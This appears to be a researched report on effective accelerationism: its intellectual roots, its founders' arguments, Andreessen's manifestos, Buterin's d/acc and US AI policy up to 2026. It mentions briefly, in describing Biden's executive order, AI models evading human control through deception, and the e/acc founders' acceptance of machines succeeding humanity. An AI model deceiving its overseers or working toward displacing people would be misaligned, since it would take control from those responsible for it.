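# How effective accelerationism spread from founders and investors into government AI policy

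## The people, the terms and American AI policy before 2024

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a movement whose supporters believe technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), should advance as fast as possible and without legal restriction. It began in May 2022 with a half-joking newsletter by four pseudonymous Twitter users. The best known of them called himself Beff Jezos, after the founder of Amazon. The movement's name was a play on effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI.

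By 2025 technology investors with similar views on AI held posts in the White House. In March 2026 President Donald Trump appointed Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile, to his council of science advisers. How much the newsletter influenced the appointments is uncertain. The investors may have taken their views from the movement, or it may have given a catchy name to views that they already held and that suited their businesses.

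### The older accelerationism

The term "accelerationism" comes from an older body of thought. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path was to withdraw from the world market or to go further into it and "accelerate the process". They leaned towards going further. In the 1990s Nick Land, a philosophy lecturer at the University of Warwick in England, took up the suggestion. He and his colleague Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed French theory with science fiction, dance music and the occult.

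Land saw capitalism as a process that runs itself, in which competition rewards whatever technology makes production more effective, the profits pay for better technology, and human intentions matter less with each round. Accelerationists call this fusion of technology and markets "technocapital". Land expected it to end in a singularity, when AI overtakes humanity and eliminates it, but he did not consider that a reason to stop the process. He also coined "hyperstition" for an idea that comes true partly because people believe and repeat it.

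The Warwick group had dissolved by the early 2000s, and the tendency got its present name only in 2010, from a critic, Benjamin Noys. It then split. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argued for a left-wing version that would turn capitalist technology, automation especially, to ends beyond capitalism. Land, who had moved to Shanghai, went to the right. He became a leading writer of the Dark Enlightenment, a movement that rejects democracy and equality, and argued that democratic politics only delays the singularity. (Far-right extremists also use "accelerationism" for the aim of hastening social collapse through violence. That usage is unrelated to e/acc.)

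The founders of e/acc kept Land's view that technology and markets are a single force that people would do better to go along with than resist. They replaced his bleak vision of the future with a hopeful one, in which intelligence, human or machine, spreads through the universe. Land has expressed support for the movement. But many people could put "e/acc" in a profile without having read him, so the label alone is poor evidence that someone shares his views on democracy.

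### Effective altruism and AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Some of its members are longtermists, who give great weight to the interests of people not yet born. They reason that if a trillion people may live in the future, cutting the risk of human extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average, more than most charities can hope to save. Many effective altruists concluded that advanced AI was among the most likely causes of extinction, and EA donors became a large source of money for AI safety, the research and advocacy concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems.

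Such worries also had roots outside EA. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, connects them with the rapid technical progress after 2012. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the danger at length in his book *Superintelligence*. The best-known public appeal came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. More than 30,000 people signed it.

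Supporters of e/acc call people who want AI slowed or regulated "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. These labels group together people who disagree with one another. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that the pause letter drew strong criticism from other researchers working on the harms of AI. These critics thought the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected damage the industry was already doing, such as discrimination by automated systems. The underlying disagreement is over how likely AI is to escape human control. The paper rejects even the division into an "ethics" camp and an "alignment" camp as a caricature, because many people fit neither, and notes that both groups support many of the same policies. EA was therefore one part of the opposition to e/acc, though it was the part the founders had in mind when they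 chose the name.

### American AI policy in 2022 and 2023

When the first e/acc posts appeared, six months before ChatGPT, America had little regulation of advanced AI for them to oppose. In the years before, according to Ritchie and colleagues, the federal discussion had been about national security and competitiveness. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had set up under the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the former defence official Robert Work, warned that America was unprepared for the AI era. It urged the country to win a global race and advised lawmakers to be cautious about regulation. The preference for fast AI development with few rules thus had official backing in Washington before e/acc existed.

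Federal policy changed quickly in 2023. In January the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Six months later, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), seven companies made promises to President Joe Biden: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists these promises and sets no penalty for breaking them. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks. They also agreed to guard the unreleased weights of their models (the numbers a model learns in training that determine its outputs), help users recognise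 AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do.

Biden went further with an executive order on 30 October 2023. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in the Federal Register, covers workers, civil rights, privacy and competition as well as safety, and much of it consists of instructions to federal agencies. Section 4.2 mattered most to the leading AI companies. In it, Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence, to tell the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company building or intending to build a "dual-use foundation model".

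The order defined such a model as one with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, which also performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. The examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards against those uses. Companies had to tell the government about

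- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

Because nobody can measure "serious risk" before a model exists, the order used computing power as a substitute until the Commerce Department worked out a better measure. The reporting threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to disclose the clusters' location and power. A cluster of that capacity, running at full speed, would take about twelve days to reach the main training threshold. Biden also told the department to propose rules requiring American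 cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models, and gave NIST 270 days to help produce guidelines for safety testing.

These were the first demands of 2023 that a leading AI company could not decline, but they were only for information. Section 4.2 did not require a company to get permission before training or releasing a model, or to reach any particular score on the tests it reported. The order also rested on presidential authority alone, so a successor could cancel it without Congress, as Trump did in January 2025. He also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

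In the week of Biden's order, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute would develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, give researchers places to test models, and work with similar institutes abroad, including Britain's. The announcement mentioned no enforcement powers.

State legislatures were busier. By late September 2023, legislators in 31 states had introduced at least 191 AI bills that year, according to a count by the software industry group BSA that Axios reported in *States fill the AI legislation void left by Congress* (2023). BSA found in *State and Local Legislatures Escalate Focus on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that only 29 of them had passed at least one chamber and 14 had become law. Deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, video or audio, were the most popular subject, and many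 other bills dealt with how state governments used AI. Some of the new laws were modest. One in Texas, which EPIC lists in *The State of State AI Laws* (2023), created a council to study AI and report to the legislature.

In September 2023, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 294, a proposal to regulate frontier models, the most capable of their time. According to *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, published by his office, companies above a certain level of computing power would have to disclose which dangers they tested for and what they would do if warning signs appeared. A reviewing body would assess the disclosures and carry out audits, and developers would be liable for harm from risks they could have foreseen. The proposal was much tougher than Biden's order. It also had a visible link to the AI safety camp, since Wiener's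 office had consulted the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, praised the bill. But SB 294 was an "intent bill", which California lawmakers publish to gather comments and which cannot pass in that form. Wiener planned to introduce a full version in January 2024.

At the end of 2023, American AI companies had a reporting duty, had made a set of promises, and faced a growing number of state bills. Opponents of AI regulation were mostly opposing rules that did not exist yet.

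### How an outsider can advise a president

An investor who wants to shape such rules from inside the government can do so in several ways, which differ mainly in what he has to give up. Full-time federal employees give up the most. They must file regular financial disclosures, and the law restricts their outside income and their part in decisions that affect their own finances, as Open Casebook's *Regulatory Design* explains. Some political appointees must also wait a year or two before they take certain private-sector work. But Maskell (2012), in *Outside Employment, "Moonlighting," by Federal Executive Branch Employees*, a report for Congress, found that rank-and-file staff could generally take a second job, subject to conflict-of-interest rules.

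A special government employee works for the government temporarily, with or without pay. The U.S. Code (*§ 202. Definitions*) allows them at most 130 days of service in any 365-day period. They typically keep their outside jobs, and a private employer may even pay them for the days they spend on government work, according to *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025*, a summary by two Democratic members of Congress of their bill to tighten the rules (Warren and Stansbury, 2025). Congress created the category in 1962 because it wanted expert advice from people who would not leave their careers to give it. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a policy group critical of the Trump administration, argues in *Unprecedented Use of Special Government Employees Raises Serious Ethical Concerns* that since 2025 the administration has let such employees run things as well as advise,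 with Elon Musk as the leading example. The group worries that someone who still draws an income from a company can influence decisions that affect it.

A seat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, or PCAST, is the lightest commitment. Its members are volunteers from outside the government who make recommendations but cannot issue rules. The categories overlap, since the great majority of special government employees sit on advisory committees. Trump re-established the council in January 2025 with room for up to 24 members. He gave one of its two chairs to his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, whose informal title is "AI czar" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership*, 2025).

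The White House named the council's first thirteen members in March 2026, in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). They included Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Taylor (2026) reports in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that eight of the council's fifteen members in Trump's first term were university scientists and two were chief executives. The new list had one university scientist, and almost everyone else was a current or former chief executive of a technology company, though the White House said more appointments would follow.

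### The main people and their degrees of attachment to e/acc

Six people recur in the story.

- **Guillaume Verdon** is a Canadian physicist and former Google quantum-computing engineer. He is the man behind Beff Jezos, as *Forbes* revealed in December 2023.
- **Marc Andreessen** co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and wrote the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), an essay in praise of technology and growth.
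- **Garry Tan** runs Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups.
- **David Sacks** is the venture capitalist whom Trump chose as AI czar.
- **Sriram Krishnan**, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a White House adviser on AI policy.
- **Michael Kratsios** directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and, as Scientific American (2026) reported, chairs the science council jointly with Sacks.

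Journalists and critics sometimes describe all these people as accelerationists, which is fair if the word means anyone who favours faster AI development with few legal limits. It is much less clear that they all belong to e/acc. Some, including Verdon, Andreessen and Tan, have used the label for themselves. Others have endorsed the movement's texts or authors without taking the label, as Land has by speaking well of e/acc from outside. Others only share its policy aims. That is the safe starting assumption for Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios, and any claim of a closer tie needs its own evidence.

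The movement is much larger if it includes everyone who shares its policy aims than if it includes only people associated with the label. Under the broader definition, most of the people on the science council might count as e/acc, including the heads of companies that sell AI chips. Andreessen is the only one of the thirteen who regularly appears in accounts of the movement.

Shared aims are also weak evidence of influence, because people had other reasons to hold them. The 2021 commission wanted America to win an AI race under light regulation, and it reported a year before the first e/acc post. Companies had commercial reasons. In 2023 Chandler Morse, who handled public policy for the software company Workday, told Axios that his side had marked up every state AI bill with changes, and he supported guardrails. Counting such people as converts would credit four pseudonymous writers with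 opinions that came from defence planners and corporate lobbyists. But someone may also pick up an argument from an e/acc post and never use the name, so the number of people who used the label is a minimum for the movement's reach.

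## What the e/acc posts and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto argue

The founders of e/acc and Marc Andreessen both wanted fast AI development with few rules, but for different reasons. The founders argued from physics that intelligence should spread through the universe, whether or not it stays human. Andreessen relied on economics and promised that machines would serve people. This difference matters when tracing the movement's influence, because an official who repeats Andreessen's economic arguments may never have encountered the founders' ideas about physics.

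### The founding posts of 2022

Jezos later admitted that his May 2022 announcement of e/acc was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly or provocative post, according to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic essay by Nadia Asparouhova in The New Atlantis. The early writing gave few reasons for its claims. Studio Dirt, which covers internet culture, quotes a founding text that describes the universe as "an optimization process creating life which constantly expands". In this view, markets and technology would evolve beyond human understanding, and people should prepare to look after whatever kind of consciousness came next.

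Jezos and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, gave their reasons in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Jezos had a personal motive for starting with physics. He recalled in a March 2023 conversation with bayeslord and Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), that physics had pulled him out of nihilism. He had been drawn to the thought that nothing matters if the universe ends in heat death, when no usable energy remains.

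The argument of the *Notes* runs roughly like this:

1. Matter with a steady supply of outside energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy and turns it into heat.
2. Life is matter that has become very good at this, and evolution favours the forms that copy themselves best.
3. Intelligence lets living things find resources faster than evolution alone would.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people. Markets send resources to the useful ones, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
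5. Regulators understand too little of this system to steer it, and when they try, they reduce the variety that lets it adapt.
6. People should therefore help the process along, towards bigger and smarter civilisations.

Supporters like to measure such growth on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. It ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. A Type I civilisation commands the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilisation that of its star, and a Type III civilisation that of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later added a formula for values between the types, K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, which puts it at 0.73, and it would need about 500 times as much to reach Type I. The scale doesn't measure how well people live, and a country could move up it by burning more fuel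 to no purpose.

### Does the physics support it?

Jeremy England, the American physicist whom the *Notes* cite, has suggested that life may have arisen because some organised arrangements of molecules shed heat better than disorganised ones. He calls the process dissipative adaptation. It draws on a result known as the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

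P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy the process produces and k is a constant of nature. Loosely, entropy measures how far energy has spread out and become useless for doing work. A change that produces a lot of entropy is very unlikely to reverse. So if a clump of matter keeps absorbing energy and shedding heat as it changes shape, it can get stuck in shapes that absorb energy well, because changing back is so unlikely.

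Jezos and bayeslord claim much more than the theorem shows when they write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, which is energy available to do work. The theorem compares a process with its own reverse, and does not rank two different futures by how much entropy they produce. England's 2013 paper on self-replication has a similar limit. If molecules copy themselves at a rate g and the copying reverses itself at a rate δ, each act of copying must produce at least k × ln(g/δ) of entropy, but a molecule that produces more than this minimum does not necessarily copy itself faster.

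Matter under a steady supply of energy also does not always end up in the state that uses the most energy. In 2021, a team that included England reported that groups of small, constantly moving robots tended to settle into patterns with little random jostling.

The founders also cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that combines three separate results. That error is minor compared with a larger problem, which is that the *Notes* extend claims about molecules to economies without any calculation. Intelligence also isn't the obvious way to use up energy. The Sun turns far more free energy into heat than all life on Earth does, and a wildfire uses up a forest's energy faster than the animals that live there.

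A supporter can answer that an intelligent civilisation outlasts a fire because it keeps finding new sources of energy. That may be true over millions of years, but it is a forecast and does not follow from the theorem.

### From what the universe does to what people should do

Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that people ought to help. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts about what happens do not by themselves establish what should happen. A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, accuses the movement of the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of treating something as good because it is natural. A commenter on the *Notes* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil.

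According to the same forum contributor, e/acc supporters tend to reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. This reply addresses what is prudent rather than what is right, and it fits badly with the rest of the e/acc case. If nobody can stop the acceleration, regulators are harmless and the movement has nothing to do, yet Jezos and bayeslord warn that over-regulation slows progress.

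A better version of the reply is that a country that slows down will fall behind, because it cannot slow the rest of the world. That worry is reasonable, but it depends on how states compete, not on thermodynamics, and it applies equally to arms races that every side would be better off without.

*What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, raises a related objection. People value growth and energy use as proxies, because these usually make lives better. One contributor argues that e/acc pursues the proxies until they diverge from the original goals, and then chooses the proxies. The contributor suspects that a committed supporter would accept this and reply that entropy was the true goal all along, and that human wishes for love, friendship and survival were the deviation.

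Nothing in physics shows which of those two positions is right. The founders could drop the cosmic premise and say that more intelligence and consciousness are good. Many people would agree with that to some degree. The founders would then be making an ordinary moral claim, which they would have to weigh against others.

### Markets and many competing AIs

Jezos and bayeslord use an argument from biology to defend markets. The British statistician Ronald Fisher showed that, under natural selection, the average fitness of a population rises faster the more its members differ in heritable fitness. Suppose, similarly, that half the capital in an economy is in firms that grow by 10% a year and half is in firms that do not grow, so that average growth is 5%. After a year the growing firms hold 52.4% of the capital, and average growth rises to 5.24%. If every firm grew at 5%, selection would have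 no differences to act on and the average would stay the same.

The arithmetic is correct, but "fitness" here means only growth. By the same arithmetic, the fastest-growing firms would take over the economy even if they sold the most addictive product or left others to clean up their pollution.

The *Notes* also argue that nobody can control such a complex system from the top. Information reaches the centre late and distorted, and if the people there are corrupt or mistaken, the whole system suffers. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar case against central planning. It is a strong objection to planning a whole economy, but a much weaker one to a single rule. Governments had to know that lead poisons children to ban it in petrol, but they didn't need a model of the whole economy.

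Supporters apply the same reasoning to AI safety. They argue that if one company or government controls the only powerful AI, one mistake or one bad ruler could be catastrophic. If thousands of AIs compete, each can check the others, and customers will abandon the ones that behave badly. Monopoly is a real danger, and many people who fear AI also fear monopoly. It is less clear whether competition removes the other dangers.

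- Customers punish a product that harms them, but not always one that harms strangers.
- AIs that companies train in similar ways may share the same faults, as computers with the same software share the same bugs.
- Attack may be easier than defence. One engineered virus could do damage that a thousand well-behaved AIs could not undo in time.

A writer defending e/acc in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, also on LessWrong, thinks the two sides differ mainly on whether markets by themselves push AI towards what people want. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), who criticise economic growth as a goal for rich countries, reach a similar diagnosis from the opposite side. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they find e/acc's blind faith in markets more worrying than its faith in technology, and argue that an economy that rewards endless growth will train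 AI to pursue it. Even academic critics tend to treat e/acc and Andreessen's manifesto as the same thing, as this paper does when it summarises the movement's arguments with a list that matches the manifesto and omits the thermodynamics.

### Whether humans or machines inherit the future

Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they do not care whether minds run on brains or computers. Some of the founders, including Jezos, call themselves post-humanists and expect consciousness to move into machines to reach the stars. They compare attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that humans would not exist if every earlier species had feared its successors, though most of those earlier species are now extinct.

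Critics take this as a willingness to see humanity die out. The LessWrong defender calls that a smear and reports Jezos as saying he does not expect a murderous AI, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less than one with more. That reason does not show that a murderous AI is unlikely, since a worse future can still happen.

A more relevant prediction in the *Notes* is that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones in evolution. The founders give no evidence that consciousness is an advantage, and bacteria have prospered for billions of years, apparently without it.

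E/acc supporters reject the charge that they oppose safety work. The New Atlantis reports that Bayeslord said he was tired of reading that e/acc did not want anyone to work on alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend. He called alignment valuable "reliability engineering", but also wanted the "apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

These hopes are older than e/acc, and others share them. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, written by a supporter, connects the movement with the extropian mailing lists, where libertarian futurists discussed mind uploading, nanotechnology and space settlement. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* describes how longtermists also picture a universe full of conscious beings. But longtermists fear that AI could prevent it, whereas the founders of e/acc trust competition to produce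 worthy successors.

### Andreessen's essay of June 2023

Andreessen's first long statement on the subject was "Why AI Will Save the World", which he published on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

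In the essay, Andreessen describes the fear of AI as a moral panic and sorts the people who spread it into two groups, named after figures from American Prohibition. The "Baptists" sincerely believe in the danger. The "Bootleggers", in SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary, take advantage of the hysteria. He means both companies that want rules to keep out competitors and researchers who are paid to warn about AI. Andreessen also has a financial interest in the debate, because his firm invests in AI companies.

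He then answers five common fears. He rejects four of them and accepts the last.

| Fear | Andreessen's answer | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI will kill humanity | AI is mathematics and code. It has no goals and is no more alive than a toaster. | A program does not have to be alive to pursue a badly chosen goal. |
| AI will damage society through hate speech and misinformation | Limits on what AI may say will grow into censorship by a small elite. | This is a reason to distrust the remedy. The harm may still be real. |
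| AI will take all the jobs | Higher productivity lowers prices, which raises demand and creates new jobs. | Earlier machines left some tasks to people. A machine that does every task more cheaply might not. |
| AI will cause crippling inequality | Owners earn most by selling to everyone, so everyone benefits. | Customers get the product but no share of the profits. |
| AI will help bad people do bad things | True, but existing laws already cover the crimes, and AI can help the defenders. | Prosecution comes after the harm, which is too late for some weapons. |

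His greatest worry is that China will win the race for AI and spread its authoritarian use of the technology worldwide. The essay ends with a five-part plan. Big AI companies should build as fast as they can, but governments should not protect them from competition. Start-ups should have the same freedom, and governments should neither help nor hinder them. Open-source AI, which anyone may download and modify, should face no regulatory barriers. Governments and companies should work together to use AI for defence against crime, cyberattack and disease. America and its allies should use the full power of business, science and government to make Western AI dominant everywhere, including in China.

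The last two parts do not fit easily with the rest. Andreessen does not want the state to regulate, but he wants it as a partner in defence and in the contest with China. If open-source models circulate freely, Chinese developers can use them too.

### The manifesto of October 2023

Four months later, Andreessen turned from AI to technology in general in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). It reads more like a creed, and most of its paragraphs begin "We believe". a16z still promotes it, and on 1 January 2026 reissued a podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, in which the firm's two founders answered listeners' questions about it.

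The Techno-Optimist Manifesto argues that growth is the source of everything good, and that it can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. It says populations are shrinking and resources are limited, so technology is the only lasting source of growth. It also argues that markets are the best way to produce technology, because prices carry information that no planner could collect and because sellers who fail their customers go out of business.

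Andreessen also answers the complaint that the rewards of innovation go to a few. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of about 50 to 1. But Nordhaus's figure is an average over past innovations, and it doesn't show who would gain from an innovation that replaced most human work.

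Energy is a major theme of the manifesto. Andreessen wants to raise everyone in the world to the energy use of rich countries, and then to multiply that by a thousand. Americans use roughly 10 kilowatts each. At a thousand times that rate, eight billion people would use 8 × 10^16 watts, which is nearly half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth and well past Type I on the Kardashev scale. Nearly all that energy would end up as heat, so people would have to use most of it away from Earth. Andreessen expects humanity to settle other planets, but nothing in the manifesto suggests that the target depends on it.

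The Techno-Optimist Manifesto's most serious moral claim is that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". If AI will cure diseases, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during a delay. But a delay might also save lives if it gave researchers time to make AI safer.

Suppose that faster AI would prevent a million deaths a year, so that a year's delay would lead to a million more deaths. The delay would save as many lives, on average, if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by 1 in 8,000. The case for delay therefore depends on whether it reduces the danger at all. Andreessen thinks there is no such danger, so he sees no benefit in delay to weigh against the deaths. His manifesto calls those deaths a form of murder, but the same reasoning would apply to anyone who invested in a games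 company when the money could have gone into medicine.

In the manifesto's best-known section, "The Enemy", Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He lists existential risk, sustainability, trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management and the precautionary principle, which holds that a new technology should be shown to be safe before it is used. He also names monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation for their own benefit.

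Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) objected that Andreessen ignored or belittled evidence of harm from technology. It also asked why an AI tutor for every child should come before clean water for the millions who lack it. Andreessen describes techno-optimism as a material philosophy, not a political one, and denies that he is a utopian. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disputed both claims. Meyer is plainly right that the manifesto is political, because its list of enemies includes socialism, central planning and "statism".

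### What Andreessen took from e/acc and what he left out

In the manifesto, Andreessen declares a belief in accelerationism and borrows Nick Land's phrase "techno-capital machine", though he does not use the label "e/acc". At the end he lists 56 "patron saints", including Land and the two e/acc founders, Jezos and bayeslord.

Some of the wording is also similar. Andreessen calls the market economy "a form of intelligence" and speaks of "embracing variance", and both ideas are central to the *Notes*. He had talked with the founders in public before he wrote either essay, so he could have picked up these ideas from them. But he cites Hayek for his view of markets, so he could have arrived at that view without e/acc.

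Andreessen leaves the founders' physics out of the manifesto, including entropy, dissipation and the will of the universe. More important, he reverses their view of humanity. The founders would accept a future that belongs to machines, which they expect to become conscious. Andreessen compares AI to a toaster, and he writes that the techno-capital machine "works for us", that people will always be the masters of technology, and that the world could hold 50 billion humans or more.

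The e/acc founders and Andreessen all trust markets, dislike central control, scorn caution and prefer business to charity. Mother Jones quotes a post in which Jezos dismissed charitable giving as a waste because charities, unlike corporations, do not sustain themselves and grow. It sets the post beside Andreessen's claim that innovation is itself philanthropic. Molly White, a writer critical of the technology industry, argues in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that e/acc and effective altruism both put only a thin layer of philosophy over the industry's old impulses. Her criticism fits Andreessen's economics better than the founders' post-humanism, since most investors can profit from AI without believing that machines should replace people.

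### How Andreessen compares with other technology leaders

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025), a University of Cambridge study, offers a rough way to compare Andreessen with his peers. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the answer to complex social problems. Pérez-Urbina listed 19 powerful people in AI: 11 chief executives, three chief technology officers and five managing partners of venture capital firms. He found 32 suitable texts by them, then chose two from each of the seven people who had written most on the subject. These 14 texts date from 2017 to 2025.

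He labelled sentences that expressed the doctrine, such as a promise of a near-utopian future, and sentences that contradicted it. He also labelled each response to a worry about AI. Dismissing the worry counted towards the doctrine, for instance, and proposing a solution that did not rely on technology counted against it. He then worked out how often each label occurred per 1,000 words, and gave the more central or forceful ones double weight. This produced a total for the doctrine (PRO) and a total against it (ANTI), from which he calculated two scores:

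- Adherence = PRO − ANTI
- Balance = the smaller of the two totals ÷ (PRO + ANTI)

A text with a PRO total of 10 and an ANTI total of 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33. Balance ranges from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly split one.

Pérez-Urbina found both of Andreessen's essays to be extreme examples of one-sided enthusiasm. The manifesto was the only one of the 14 texts that acknowledged no concerns, and it contained the most dismissals of other people's concerns. Later essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI, the investor Vinod Khosla and Sundar Pichai of Google were also at the top of the adherence scale. At the other end, a 2023 speech by Dario Amodei of Anthropic on his company's safety policy was strongly and rather one-sidedly against the doctrine. Hemant Taneja, another investor, wrote one of the most balanced texts. Five of the seven authors scored higher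 in their second text than in their first. Pichai moved from mild scepticism in 2020 to strong enthusiasm in 2025.

The study is better evidence of Andreessen's tone than of anything else. Pérez-Urbina alone devised the labels, chose the weights and coded the sentences, and he describes his paper as an argument against the doctrine. A text that rebuts a worry gains points for adherence whether or not the rebuttal is correct. Two texts are too few to establish a trend in anyone's beliefs, and Pérez-Urbina warns that an author may have been addressing a different audience. He left out tweets and podcasts, so Elon Musk does not appear in the results. The e/acc founders do not appear either, so the scores cannot show whether they influenced anybody.

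### Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain network, offered the main rival version of techno-optimism in "My techno-optimism", an essay published in November 2023, six weeks after the manifesto. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he thought that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that markets alone will not always lead in the right direction. He called his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for defence, though he also uses it for decentralisation, democracy and differential development, which means speeding up some technologies ahead of others.

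Buterin wants to favour technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. He gives examples in several fields:

- against disease, better ventilation, vaccines and early detection of outbreaks;
- against cyberattack, secure software and cryptography;
- against misinformation, tools that let users with opposing views check claims together;
- against war and disaster, infrastructure that keeps working when part of it fails.

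His reason is partly political. He argues that people can stay free when defence is easy but look to a strong ruler for protection when attack is easy. He can therefore share the e/acc founders' fear of central control without accepting their faith that competition will take care of safety.

He disagrees completely with Andreessen about AI. He sees it as a new kind of mind that could displace humanity, not just another tool. He also doubts that a balance among many AIs would last, because one might become far more capable than the rest. He hopes instead for AI that extends human abilities, perhaps eventually through direct links between brains and computers.

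In a second essay, in January 2025, he considered what governments might do if the danger grew. He preferred to start with legal liability for harm. He suggested that, if that was not enough, controls could be built into industrial AI hardware so that the world could cut its available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

The weak point of d/acc is that defensive and offensive technologies are hard to separate. The biology that helps to design a vaccine can also help to design a virus, and an AI that finds faults in software can repair or exploit them. Somebody has to decide which projects count as defensive, and Buterin is wary of giving any central body that power. Still, his essays show that a person can want rapid progress, distrust governments and take the risks of AI seriously at the same time, so he does not fit the movement's division of people into accelerationists and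 "decels".

### Which claims could become law

The founders of e/acc left lawmakers little to work with. Asparouhova observes that the movement is not prescriptive and has no agenda, and the *Notes* contain no proposal more definite than a warning against over-regulation. Andreessen's essays are more useful to a legislator. These claims could become law or government policy:

- **Companies should be free to build AI as fast as they can.** Congress could refuse to require licences for AI models, and could stop the states from requiring them.
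- **Open-source AI should face no barriers.** A law could exempt people who release open models from reporting duties or from liability.
- **Governments should punish harmful uses of AI, not restrict its development.** Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, presents this as the firm's core principle in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. Legislators could carry it out by extending existing laws on fraud, hacking and weapons.
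- **The state should use AI for defence.** This needs budgets and contracts more than new rules.
- **America should beat China.** Subsidies, government purchasing and trade policy could all serve this aim, though it does not settle whether to sell American chips and models to China or to withhold them.
- **The world needs far more energy.** Governments could issue permits for nuclear plants and power lines more quickly.

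Andreessen's demand that big companies not capture their regulators is harder to legislate. Competition law covers part of it, but no statute can guarantee that officials will resist lobbying.

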